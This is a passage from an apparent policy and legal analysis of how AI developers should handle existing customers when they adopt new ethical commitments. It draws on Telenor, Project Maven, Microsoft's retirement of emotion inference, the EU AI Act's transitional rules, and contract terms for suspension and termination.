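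The agreement came too late for many of those already dismissed. When Alam wrote, the programme had registered 10,547 children, of whom 8,067 had enrolled in school. Few owners had admitted to employing children, so most children were never registered and could not join. The stipend was 300 taka a month, about $7, when even low-paid child workers earned around 500. None of the children he interviewed had received everything they were owed. The fall to 4.5% measures how well the programme removed children from factories, but it is little evidence of how they lived afterwards. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* lists, among the project's later work, a pilot system for tracking the effects on former child workers.

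Factory managers also enforced the age limit crudely, judging children by their size because Bangladesh did not register births. Tall 13-year-old girls kept their jobs, while smaller children, some perhaps malnourished, lost theirs.

### Russia and the exit that keeps moving

Western companies' experience in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that waiting to leave until no one will be hurt can also go badly. The Telenor and Bangladesh cases alone might suggest that a company should wait that long.

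Heineken announced in March 2022 that it would leave Russia, a new commitment that conflicted with its existing business there. It said it would keep operating on a smaller scale during the handover to protect its employees and reduce the risk of nationalisation. During that time, its Russian subsidiary launched dozens of new products. Heineken completed the sale in August 2023 for one euro, with a three-year job guarantee for about 1,800 staff.

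Unilever stayed in Russia longer and did not sell its business there until October 2024. It stopped imports and advertising in 2022 but kept selling food and hygiene products made in Russia, arguing that the Russian state would take over any business it abandoned. That fear was reasonable, since Russia took control of Carlsberg's subsidiary in July 2023, weeks after the Danish brewer had agreed to sell it.

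Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (2022), studied about 1,400 EU and G7 companies that had subsidiaries in Russia at the time of the invasion. By late November 2022, fewer than 9% had disposed of at least one subsidiary. Researchers at Yale disputed this finding and listed more than 1,000 companies that had cut back. The two counts measure different things, since a company that has suspended sales and is looking for a buyer has cut back but hasn't divested. Many of the companies that remained had commercial reasons to stay, and the count doesn't distinguish these from real concern for staff.

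Concern for dependants can justify delay indefinitely, because a working business always has employees and customers. A delay is easier to justify if the company can name what it will achieve in that time, as Heineken could with a buyer and a job guarantee. But the risk that Russia would seize an abandoned business could have justified another year in 2022, and again in 2023. During each of those years, the companies that stayed paid taxes to a government at war.

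### What an AI developer can take from these exits

Telenor's refusal to activate interception protected customers only while Telenor owned the network. Selling to a worse owner is a form of irresponsible exit because the seller is no longer involved, and may even look better for leaving, while the means of harm stay in use, possibly with fewer limits.

An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it banned emotion scoring at work, then sold its scoring product to a smaller company with no such rule. The developer would keep its commitment, but the call centre's staff would still be scored every day, and the new owner would hold years of their voice recordings. Stored AI conversations can reveal more than Telenor's records, which showed who had contacted whom but not what they said. Before any transfer, a developer should find out who will control the service afterwards, delete data that the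 successor does not need, and write its limits into the contract. If the buyer changes, the developer should repeat the assessment.

A reseller could make a mistake similar to that of the factory managers who judged age by size. If it has to enforce a ban on emotion scoring but cannot see how its customers use the software, it might cut off every call centre and keep serving a law firm that scores its staff. The developer's rule would look strict but often penalise the wrong customers. The developer could reduce this risk by asking the reseller in advance how it plans to identify violations, and by giving wrongly excluded customers a way to appeal.

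AI developers will seldom be able to use Telenor's strongest defence. A company that hosts a model on its own servers abroad can usually delete data or stop a harmful use without endangering anyone's life, and it doesn't need a junta's approval to leave. A developer's position is closer to Telenor's when the model runs in a government's data centre and the developer has local staff who may be at risk if it tries to withdraw the system.

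The Bangladesh case also applies to some customers better than others. Children there lost wages their families lived on, whereas the call centre's staff would lose little if the scoring stopped tomorrow. The order matters much more for the hospital's patients, so a replacement check for exhausted clinicians should be working before the old one ends.

An AI developer also has less excuse for having no plan than Telenor, which did not choose the date of the coup. Because the developer decides when to publish a new commitment, it can identify the deployments that will conflict with it and talk to the people affected before the commitment takes effect.

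## Should deployments made before a commitment be exempt from it?

Even a developer that plans well will find customers who signed up before the new rule and want to carry on as before. Grandfathering would let them. The case for it has three premises:

1. The customer relied on a promise. It wrote software, trained staff and perhaps turned down other suppliers because the developer had agreed to serve it.
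2. The customer could not foresee the rule, so it had no chance to plan for it.
3. A developer that upsets such arrangements makes its future promises worth less, and customers will invest less in its products.

Each of these premises has some merit, but they support compensation or extra time for existing customers better than a lasting exemption from the new rule.

### What the customer relied on

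A customer can rely only on what the developer promised. A two-year contract justifies relying on the service for two years, not indefinitely. Many contracts promise less, because they let the developer revise its usage policy during the term, though contract law limits such clauses. A customer's claim to have relied on the developer is most convincing when the developer knew about the use and encouraged it. If the developer's sales staff helped the call centre design its emotion scores, the developer can hardly argue that the customer alone took the risk.

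Even then, the call centre mostly stands to lose money. The developer can refund prepaid fees and help pay for a new bonus scheme, which would cover the loss without prolonging the scoring. The staff never agreed to the contract, and the two companies had no right to bargain away the staff's interests.

The hospital's patients are also not parties to the contract, and money is a poor remedy for an injury. But a patient with an exhausted surgeon is in the same danger whether the contract is a month old or five years old. The danger is therefore no reason to favour old contracts, though it is a reason to protect patients during a wind-down.

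### Whether the customer could have foreseen the rule

Legal scholars have argued about this premise for decades, because every new law disappoints someone who planned around the old one. If a government starts taxing the interest on bonds that used to be tax-free, the bonds people already own lose value at once, even if the tax applies only to future interest. A rule that seems to affect only the future can therefore still upset past decisions. In *Legal Transitions* (1977), an article about tax reform, Michael Graetz argued that investors should not expect the law to stay the same. Where a change would harm people too much, he preferred to delay it or phase it in rather than exempt what they already held.

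In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Louis Kaplow compared legal change to other business risks, such as a fall in demand. He compared exemptions to free insurance against that risk. A company that expects an exemption has less reason to ask whether its product might turn out to be harmful.

Suppose emotion scoring would cost the call centre $100,000 to install and would save it $150,000, but there is a 40% chance of a ban before it saves anything. The expected saving is 0.6 × $150,000, or $90,000, which is less than the installation cost. If the call centre expects an exemption, it can count on the full $150,000, and installing the system becomes worthwhile. The prospect of an exemption would therefore encourage the kind of deployment that the rule was supposed to prevent.

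Saul Levmore stressed in *Changes, Anticipations, and Reparations* (1999) that people who expect no relief from a new rule have a reason to adapt before it arrives.

By this reasoning, the call centre has a weak claim to an exemption if it signed recently. Microsoft gave up general-purpose emotion inference in 2022, and the European ban on reading workers' emotions has applied since February 2025. A manager who signed in 2026 had plenty of warning, even outside Europe. An exemption would leave that manager better off than a competitor who heeded the warnings and built a bonus scheme without emotion scores.

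Other rules are harder to predict. A warehouse owner might have guessed that Anthropic would tighten its safety rules for robots, but not that it would require a separate controller. The incentive argument is weak here, because refusing relief cannot improve a decision made by someone who could not have foreseen the rule. The argument also assumes that new rules are usually better than old ones, since adapting early to a bad rule wastes money. The warehouse owner therefore has a fair claim to an exemption, but only for the time needed to install the controller.

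### When one company writes both the contract and the rule

Graetz, Kaplow and Levmore wrote about governments changing the law for businesses that had made bargains with one another. When a developer's new commitment disrupts a bargain, the developer is itself a party to that bargain.

A developer knows about a new rule before its customers do. It may spend months drafting a policy while its sales staff sign contracts for uses that the policy will forbid. Even customers who follow the public debate cannot read the drafts, so the developer may be partly at fault if they don't foresee the rule. It could avoid this by warning new customers that a use is under review, or by offering only short contracts for that use until the review is over.

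The developer should pay part of the cost of ending a deployment that conflicts with a new commitment, through refunds or help with a replacement. If customers bore the whole cost, the developer would have little reason to examine a use before selling it. An exemption spares the developer this expense, but the deployment can go on harming the people the commitment is meant to protect.

Customers also have more reason to doubt a developer's rule than a law. A legislature normally has to debate a law in public, but a company can adopt or abandon a commitment by editing a web page, as Google did when it dropped its pledge against AI for weapons in February 2025. A developer could announce a rule as a pretext for escaping a contract that had become unprofitable. A customer facing termination can reasonably ask whether the developer is applying the rule to its own products and to its most profitable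 clients. If it is not, the customer has good grounds to object, but the best remedy is usually to apply the rule to those products and clients too.

The third premise is right that breaking arrangements devalues a developer's promises, but a commitment is also a promise, made to the public, the developer's employees and people whom its models might harm. An exemption protects the developer's reputation with existing customers but damages its reputation with everyone else. The developer can reduce this conflict by stating in future contracts what will happen if a use becomes prohibited. Enforcing those terms would not break a promise to a customer who had agreed to them.

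### Harm, haste and old designs

The main objection to exempting earlier deployments is that the date of a contract does not change the harm. If emotion scoring injures workers, it injures those scored under an old contract just as much as those scored under a new one. Justifying an exemption would therefore require some other difference between customers with old contracts and customers with new ones.

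An exemption is sometimes justified. Altering a working system can cost far more than building a compliant one from the start, and a sudden change can create dangers of its own. Some rules also have little to do with harm to outsiders. If a developer starts to require a new form of record-keeping for its own convenience, exempting old customers may hurt nobody. The developer therefore needs to know why it adopted the rule before deciding whom to exempt.

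Exempting existing deployments also gives customers a reason to sign up before the cutoff. Suppose a developer announces in March that it will accept no new emotion-scoring customers after June, but that existing ones may stay. Anyone interested has three months to sign up, and the developer's sales staff have an incentive to encourage them. The developer can prevent this by closing the service to new customers on the day of the announcement.

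A lasting exemption also gives old customers an advantage over newcomers, who have to pay to comply. If the exemption ends when a customer changes its system, the customer has a reason not to improve it. This is a serious drawback in AI, where an old model may lack safeguards its successors have.

### Four ways to treat an existing customer

Developers who speak of honouring existing arrangements may mean quite different things.

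- A *permanent exemption* lets the customer continue for as long as it likes. The companion app Replika came close to this in 2023, when it restored erotic role-play only for older accounts.
- An *exemption until expiry* lasts as long as the current contract. It respects what the customer bargained for, but its length depends on the contract and not on the harm.
- An *exemption for existing uses but not new ones* stops the conflict from growing. The call centre could go on scoring the team it already scores, but could not extend the system to a second office. The developer has to define a "use" precisely enough to notice when the customer goes beyond it.
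- With *no exemption*, the rule binds old and new customers from the same date. That date may still be months away. A delay that applies to everyone gives customers time to adapt without favouring those who signed first.

Developers can combine these, and can also set an end date of their own choosing for existing customers.

### Google and Project Maven

Google exempted Project Maven, its drone-video contract with the US Defense Department, until the contract expired. The contract ran for 18 months from September 2017. Google described the work as low-resolution object identification intended to save lives. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon had asked bidders to help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones so that the military could better target strikes against the Islamic State. Google had tried to keep its role quiet by working through a contractor, ECS Federal.

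After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, nearly a dozen employees resigned in protest and several thousand signed an open letter against it. More than 700 academics called on Google to terminate the contract. But on 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would continue the work until the contract ran out in March 2019 and would not renew it.

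Later that month Google published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to support AI for weaponised systems. Maven is therefore a core case, but its history is unusual because protests over the deployment helped produce the commitment that conflicted with it.

Google responded to the demand for cancellation by writing, "Google Cloud honors its contracts." It said it would not seek follow-on work on Maven, and in the meantime would meet its obligations in a way that suited the customer in the long term and was consistent with the new principles.

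All of this is hard to reconcile. If the work was consistent with the principles, they gave Google no reason to stop in March 2019, but if it was inconsistent, Google spent nine months doing something it had just ruled out. Google could have resolved this by dropping the parts of the work closest to targeting, but it did not publicly identify any such change.

Google's exemption for Maven covered little work and was short, but only because the contract was short. Google had told employees that Maven was only a $9 million project, while internally its executives saw the potential for $250 million a year, so by declining to renew, it gave up much more business than it kept. Had Google signed for ten years, it would have kept working on drone video until 2027 under the same principle of honouring contracts. A company that wants to respect its contracts therefore needs to cap how long the exemption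 lasts for long ones.

Google's connection with Maven did not completely end with the contract. In March 2019 The Intercept obtained an email to employees from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker confirmed that Google would not renew the contract, but wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. That company would do some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, without using Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. Walker did not say which parts of the project would run on Google's servers or how Google would be paid.

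Google could reasonably defend this arrangement. It had promised not to supply AI for weapons, and renting out standard computing power is different from building software that finds objects in drone footage. The new contractor could also have rented similar servers elsewhere. But an outsider who heard in 2018 that Google was leaving Maven would probably not have expected the project to run partly on Google's machines. A developer can narrow a commitment by defining it tightly as well as by exempting old contracts, and the public is less likely to notice a tight definition.

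Google applied its AI Principles more strictly to new business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reports that the company withdrew because it was unsure the work would fit the principles and because it objected to the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to a single bidder. The second reason was commercial, so JEDI is weak evidence of how much revenue Google would give up for the principles alone. But it does show that Google treated old and new work differently, since similar doubts about Maven were not enough for it to end that contract early.

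### Microsoft's later date for existing customers

In 2022, Microsoft decided to stop inferring emotions from faces. It sold the feature to many customers through Face API, a cloud service, so it had no single contract it could let expire. It chose one end date for all of them, about a year after the announcement. It stopped accepting new customers on the day of the announcement to prevent a rush of sign-ups before the feature ended.

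This exemption was cleaner than Google's because its length did not depend on when anyone had signed. One weakness was that every existing customer got the same 374 days, whatever it did with the results. The retired features included the detection of smiles, facial hair and make-up as well as emotion, gender and age. A photo app could spend the extra year looking for smiles without hurting anyone, but an employer could also spend it judging staff by their expressions, even though Microsoft had just warned that such features could lead to stereotyping, discrimination and the unfair denial of services.

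Microsoft kept facial recognition, which identifies a person or checks whether two images show the same person, available to customers whose use it approved. New customers needed approval immediately, while existing customers had a year to get it. Microsoft required the same kind of approval for some of its voice services, including speaker recognition. Simpler functions, such as detecting whether a face is blurred or has glasses, stayed open to everyone.

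Under this system, existing customers have to meet the same standard as new ones but get more time to do so. The developer also learns what its existing customers are doing, which it would not learn under a blanket exemption. The system would be better if the developer reviewed the most dangerous uses first, so that they did not all continue for the full year. However, the developer needs staff to read the applications, and the system works only if it can cut off customers who fail or never apply.

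### Where the EU's AI Act draws the line

European lawmakers faced the same choice for a whole market and based their answer mainly on how serious the danger is. The AI Act bans some practices and allows others that it classes as *high-risk*, such as the use of AI in recruitment, subject to requirements that include documentation and human oversight.

The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. According to Mondaq, they cover every AI system in the EU, including those that reached the market before that date.

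The European Union's AI Act is much more lenient toward high-risk systems. *Article 111* exempts most older ones from the Act's requirements until their design changes significantly, though never from its prohibitions. *Recital 177*, part of the Act's preamble, lists the official reasons as legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and continuity for users. These are close to the premises of the grandfathering argument.

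The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several of the dates when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The transitional rules are now as follows.

| Type of system or model | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Practices prohibited by the original Act | Any date | Must have stopped by 2 February 2025 |
| AI for non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Any date | Prohibited from 2 December 2026 |
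| Generative AI that must mark its output as artificial | 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| AI components of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
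| Other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |

For high-risk systems, the earlier date applies to sensitive uses listed in the Act, and the later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the other older systems have a deadline. Only the last row contains an exemption with no end date.

The new prohibition covers AI systems that produce intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. These include what the press calls nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. Companies had a little over four months to prepare after the amendment came into force, and existing apps got no more time than new ones. The Council of the European Union (2026) acknowledges that the new prohibitions interfere with the freedom to run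 a business, but justifies this by the need to protect the rights of others, which applies regardless of when an app was launched.

The ban allows a general image generator that could produce such pictures to stay on the market if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against producing them. Developers can therefore end the harmful use without withdrawing the whole product.

Refusing to exempt existing deployments does not ensure compliance. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of the ban on 2 December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to test the law, but a developer that hosts its own model could have enforced a similar rule within minutes.

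The exemption for high-risk systems can extend well beyond the original purpose of grandfathering because it applies to the product rather than the customer. According to the amendment's preamble, a vendor that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline may keep supplying units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore buy an exempt system in 2030, years after the rules took effect, even though it had ample warning of them and never relied on the old law. The vendor also has a reason to get one unit onto the market before the deadline and to leave the design unchanged afterwards.

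The 2026 amendment also enlarged the exempt group by moving the cut-off, originally 2 August 2026, 16 months later for listed uses and two years later for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed it because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and it would be unfair to punish a company for missing a standard that does not exist yet. This justifies postponing the duty until the standards are ready, but it does not explain why a system should stay exempt for years afterwards.

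The results can look odd. If the call centre were in the EU, by February 2025 it would have had to stop using software that inferred its workers' emotions from their voices. The same software used on callers would normally count as high-risk, but if the vendor had put it on the market before 2 December 2027, it could remain exempt from the high-risk requirements indefinitely. Other laws, including data protection law, would still protect callers.

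A developer should be more willing to copy the European approach to prohibited practices than the European approach to high-risk systems. Lawmakers have to find a compromise among thousands of companies they do not control, whereas a developer deals with its own customers, can often see what they do, and can set a deadline for each one.

### What this means for the three customers

The call centre should get no exemption for scoring its staff. If it signed the contract in good faith and the developer encouraged this use, it has a claim to refunds and to help with a new bonus scheme.

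The hospital may need an exemption to protect its patients until it has a replacement for the exhaustion check. In the meantime, the developer could switch off the "distressed" readout if that is technically possible. Because the exemption would be for the patients' sake, a hospital that signed a week before the rule should get the same treatment as one that signed five years earlier.

The developer has to decide whether the exemption depends on when the reseller signed its contract or when each of the reseller's customers started using the feature. If it exempts the reseller's whole contract, every firm the reseller signs up next year will get the old terms, much as later buyers do under the European exemption. The developer should limit any exemption to firms that were already using the feature on the day of the announcement, and ask the reseller how many there are. The developer may not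 be able to check the number, but if it grows during the wind-down, that would show the reseller was still selling the forbidden use.

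## Does contract law let a developer end or change the service?

A developer that refuses to exempt a customer still has a contract with it. Standard terms, which most customers accept with a click, usually give the developer wide freedom to change the rules or end the service. Signed contracts with large customers often give the developer much less freedom. A developer that has promised to serve a customer until a fixed date can rarely use its own new policy as a legal excuse for stopping early.

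### How a new rule reaches an old customer

A usage policy binds customers through *incorporation by reference*, meaning the contract makes a separate document part of its terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate its usage policy, list of supported regions and service-specific terms. The company can therefore change these terms by editing one web page instead of renegotiating thousands of contracts.

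Whether the edited page binds existing customers depends on the clause about changes. Anthropic may update its terms, and the changes take effect 30 days after it posts them. They do not apply retroactively, so a customer is not in breach for what it did under the old version. Google (2026) uses the same 30-day period for material changes to its cloud terms. A customer that disagrees with a change may stop using the service or terminate the contract, but continuing to use the service counts as accepting the change.

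Under its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of important changes, but the changes don't apply to order forms that both sides signed before the notice. Those customers keep the policies in force at their latest order or renewal, unless they start using a newer feature. In effect, they have an exemption until expiry. If OpenAI banned scoring employees' emotions, a call centre with a signed two-year order could continue the practice until renewal. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, a revised agreement took effect in January 2026. The version for US government buyers, approved that April, keeps the exception for signed orders.

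Courts also limit these clauses. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court refused to let a bank use its right to change account terms to impose arbitration on existing customers, because the original terms had not covered how to resolve disputes. California law governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms for most customers outside Europe. A new ban on a harmful use is probably more likely to survive a challenge than the bank's change was, since customers expect a usage policy to contain bans. A rule requiring the warehouse owner to install a separate robot controller is easier to challenge.

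### Suspending and terminating

Suspension is the fastest remedy. Anthropic may suspend any customer it suspects of a violation or whose service has become materially more expensive to provide, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Google Cloud added a suspension clause on generative AI safety and abuse in October 2024.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it suspend access in a "Security Emergency", a term broad enough to include a use that poses a credible risk of harm to a third party. OpenAI can therefore stop a dangerous use even if a signed order protects the customer from the new policy. However, it must try to keep the suspension narrow and restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* allowed it to terminate the contract on similar grounds.

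*Termination for cause* lets one party end the contract because the other has broken it. Both companies' standard terms give the party in breach 30 days to fix the breach. In a core case, this clause helps the developer only if the new rule already binds the customer and the customer refuses to comply.

*Termination for convenience* means ending a contract without needing a breach. Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives neither side this right. The agreement's listed options for a customer who dislikes an update are to stop using the service or to terminate under the termination clause, but that clause covers only breach and insolvency. A customer who stops using the service may still owe its minimum payment.

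Cloud companies can make stronger promises. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises in its customer agreement to give at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using. The exceptions include emergencies, legal compliance and risk of harm to AWS or its services. The agreement does not separately list harm to other people, so a new ethical commitment would not clearly release AWS from the notice requirement.

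None of these termination rights guarantees that the service will end well for the customer. Anthropic's clause on termination for convenience does not provide a refund or help with moving to another supplier. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes fees generally non-refundable.

### What large customers get instead

Large customers often negotiate their own terms. Most of those contracts are private, but the terms for US government agencies are public and show how much the protections can differ. The public terms include Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, and OpenAI's government agreement.

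| Contract | When a new usage rule applies | Can the developer leave without a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard | 30 days after posting | Yes, on 30 days' notice |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | After at least 30 days' notice if the change is material, but not to orders already signed | No general right |
| Anthropic, US government | At the next order term, or earlier if the agency buys more services | No general right |
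| OpenAI, US government | Material changes need both sides' signatures | No general right |

The government terms also give agencies some help with transitions. If Anthropic removes a country from its supported list, an agency using the service there normally gets six months to move. OpenAI promises to refund the unused part of any contracted service it discontinues. Both companies agree to keep performing the contract while certain disputes are pending, which could oblige a developer to keep providing the service for a use it believes breaks its rules.

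The customers with the most power to cause harm may therefore be the hardest to stop serving. If a developer publishes a commitment without checking its signed contracts, it may be able to enforce that commitment against a small business within a month, but not against a government department for years.

### Why a new policy is a poor excuse

Contract law sometimes releases a party when events make performance impossible or pointless. English law calls this *frustration*. It doesn't cover events the party brought about by its own choice, a limit known as *self-induced frustration*.

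The leading case is *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935). Maritime, a Canadian fishing company, had chartered a trawler, the *St Cuthbert*, which needed a government licence to use its net. Maritime applied for licences for five trawlers and received three. It assigned them to other vessels and then argued that the lack of a licence had ended the charter. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, held that Maritime still owed the hire because it had chosen to leave the *St Cuthbert* without a licence.

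A developer that voluntarily adopts a new commitment has even less excuse than Maritime, which the government forced to do without two licences.

American law reaches a similar result. Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that many US courts follow, excuses a party from performing if an event makes performance impracticable "without his fault". The contract must also have rested on the assumption that the event would not happen. A board's decision to adopt a policy is the company's own act, and the company can still run the model as before.

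Many contracts also contain a *force majeure* clause, which excuses failures to perform caused by outside events. OpenAI's clause covers conditions beyond a party's reasonable control, including government action and "labor conditions". A strike by engineers who refuse to work on a military contract might qualify, but management's decision to adopt their demands as company policy probably would not.

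The developer has a better argument if it discovers a serious danger after signing. The official comments on section 261 say that performance can be impracticable if it would create a disproportionate risk of injury, including to people outside the contract. A developer could argue that this excuses it from running a deployed model if it learns that the model can guide novices through making a biological weapon and no safeguard works. The customer could reply that the developer built the model and should have tested it properly. The developer's argument depends on the danger itself, and publishing a policy about it adds little.

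Section 264 of the Restatement treats a government order or regulation that prevents performance as the kind of event that can excuse a party from performing. A developer may therefore be able to stop emotion scoring at once in a country that bans it, but not in a country where only the developer's own policy forbids it.

### Agreement, expiry or breach

If the contract gives the developer no right to leave and the law gives it no excuse, three ways out remain.

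The developer can negotiate an *agreed exit*, for example by offering the call centre compensation for ending the scoring early. This is usually the best route because the two sides can agree on the end date, what happens to the data and help with the move. But the customer can refuse or demand a very high price.

A developer can wait for the contract to expire, as Google did with Project Maven. This breaks no promise to the customer but lets the harm continue until then.

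The developer can also *breach the contract and pay damages*. Damages normally aim to put the customer where it would have been if the developer had performed, minus losses the customer could reasonably have avoided. Common-law courts seldom order a company to keep providing a service if money is an adequate remedy. A hospital would have a stronger case for such an order than a call centre, since money can't easily replace a safety check.

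Breaching the contract may cost the developer little. Suppose the call centre pays $4,000 a month and spent $100,000 installing the system. Anthropic's standard terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement generally cap liability at 12 months' payments, which here is $48,000. Anthropic's terms also exclude liability for anticipated savings and the cost of buying a substitute, the losses a departing supplier is most likely to cause.

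OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to "willful misconduct", and a customer could argue that deliberately abandoning a contract qualifies. Anthropic's standard cap has no such exception. California law restricts limits on liability for wilful injury, but in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court said companies may still limit damages for a pure breach of contract. A developer that knowingly breaks a contract for ethical reasons may therefore owe the customer much less than the harm it causes.

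### Does paying damages settle the matter?

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a contractual duty means only that you must pay damages if you don't perform. Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz defend a modern version in *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011), arguing that commercial parties often agree, in effect, that the seller will either perform or pay, and set the price accordingly. On that view, a developer that ends a service and pays what it owes customers for doing so has kept its promise to them.

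Seana Shiffrin objects in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007) that people should normally do what they promised, and that paying the value of the promise is not the same. A hospital that arranged its night shifts around a fatigue check wanted the check, and it had no chance to decide whether to accept money instead.

Shiffrin's objection is persuasive for the hospital but weaker for the call centre. The contract could not override the staff's interests, so the call centre cannot reasonably complain that the scoring stopped. But a payment capped at $48,000 may not cover what the call centre spent in reliance on the developer. The developer should cover the call centre's reasonable losses even where the contract lets it pay less.

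Damages also go only to the customer. OpenAI's agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights, so if the fatigue check disappeared, a patient could not claim under the contract, and the developer could pay the hospital in full while leaving the patient unprotected.

Whether to breach should therefore depend on how bad the continuing use is. If people are losing their jobs because of emotion scoring, breaking the contract and paying damages may be better than honoring it for a year. If the new rule mainly concerns record-keeping, the developer should honor the contract until it ends.

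### French and European limits on sudden endings

Some countries restrict abrupt endings even where the contract allows them. Article L. 442-1 of the French Commercial Code makes a company liable if it abruptly ends an *established commercial relationship*, in whole or in part, without adequate written notice. Courts consider how long the relationship has lasted, among other things, and may decide that the notice in the contract was too short. Damages usually reflect the profit margin the other side lost during the months of notice it should have received. Since 2019, a company that gives 18 months' notice can't be liable for giving too little, and a shorter period is often enough.

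French law allows a party to end the relationship immediately if the other side has failed to perform or in a case of force majeure. A supplier's new ethical policy doesn't meet either condition. A developer that stopped providing one important feature to a long-standing French reseller could also face a claim, since the law covers partial endings. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms choose Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, and lawyers dispute whether the French rule overrides such a choice.

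The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers move between cloud services. It probably covers many hosted AI models, though its definition of covered services does not mention them. Under the Act's original timetable, a customer can start a switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, but may take up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the switch, the provider must give reasonable help and maintain continuity. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

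These rules don't require a supplier to keep serving a customer, as Constantin noted about Cursor. A customer whose supplier gives notice could start switching immediately and argue that the contract must stay in force until the switch is complete, but it is unclear whether that argument would succeed once the supplier has decided to end the contract.

The Act also protects the customer's data better than the customer's use of that data. The hospital could take its records and the model's past outputs with it, but not the developer's model, so it would still need a replacement that recognises exhaustion reliably.

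Article 13 of the Data Act presumes that a term one business imposes on another is unfair if it lets the first end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. Whether the notice is unreasonably short depends partly on whether the other business can switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose. But Article 13 covers only terms about data access, data use and related duties, so it may not apply to a clause that just ends access to a model.

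### Writing the exit into the contract

Developers can avoid many of these conflicts by agreeing in advance what will happen if a use becomes prohibited. Four clauses would help.

- A *policy-change trigger* lets the developer restrict a use under a signed contract when it publishes a new rule against that use. The clause should require that the rule addresses a risk to people and applies to all comparable customers, and should exclude changes made to save money.
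- *Staged restriction* sets the order of events. The customer stops expanding the prohibited use on the day of the announcement, switches it off by a set date and keeps the rest of the service. Severe harm shortens the timetable. A danger to dependants, such as the hospital's patients, can lengthen it.
- *Data return* says what the customer can export, in what format and by when, and when the developer deletes its copy. The contract should settle awkward cases early. Under both companies' standard terms the customer owns the model's outputs, so the call centre could ask for years of emotion scores about its staff. A developer that doesn't want to hand them over needs to say so before it sells the service.
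- *Flow-down* requires a reseller to put the same rules, including the trigger, into its own customers' contracts, and to forward notices promptly. It should also let the developer cut off one offending firm without cutting off the rest. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar mechanism. It can ask a customer to suspend an end user who breaks the rules, and can do so itself if the customer fails to act.

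A flow-down clause does not relieve the developer of responsibility. The International Bar Association's *Handbook for lawyers* explains that companies can allocate legal and financial risk by contract, but can't transfer their human-rights responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles. If the reseller ignores the clause, the developer still has to respond.

A developer can also attach new conditions to particular models. Anthropic's service-specific terms let it designate "Covered Models", for which it may keep and review customers' data for safety, even if it had earlier promised a customer not to retain any. A customer that wants that promise kept may be able to use a different model. This is less disruptive than changing the rules for every model at once, but it also shows how easily terms incorporated into a contract can override a negotiated promise.

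Customers have a serious objection to a clause that lets the developer change the service when it adopts new commitments. Such a clause would be unfair even if it were called a safety measure, because the developer would write the rule, choose its date and decide who had broken it, while the customer would pay to rebuild its systems. A hospital that accepted the clause could buy a three-year service and have the supplier change it after three months.

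A developer that uses the trigger clause should refund unused fees, release the customer from minimum payments and share the cost of moving. For example, it could reimburse half of any installation cost the customer has not yet recovered. If the call centre's $100,000 system was meant to last three years and the rule came after one, about $67,000 would remain and the developer would pay about $33,000. Splitting the cost gives both sides a reason to avoid uses that are likely to be banned. The developer's share could be larger if its sales staff had recommended the use. An outside arbitrator could quickly decide whether the developer had used the clause for a genuine safety reason.

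## How much notice should customers get?

A developer must give at least the notice its contract requires, which is often 30 days under standard terms. How much more it should give, if any, depends mainly on how much harm the use does each day and how quickly customers can replace the service. With too little notice, people lose the service before anything can replace it, but too much means the developer spends months supplying a use that it has publicly called wrong.

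### What customers need the time for

Customers need time to find and test a replacement, move their data, and warn their own users. A customer that thinks the developer has misunderstood how it uses the service also needs a chance to object before losing access.

Only one of these tasks, finding a replacement, normally requires the forbidden use to continue. The call centre can download its records after the scoring stops, and it can tell its supervisors about the change in an afternoon. A developer can therefore switch off the harmful function early and leave the rest of the account open for much longer.

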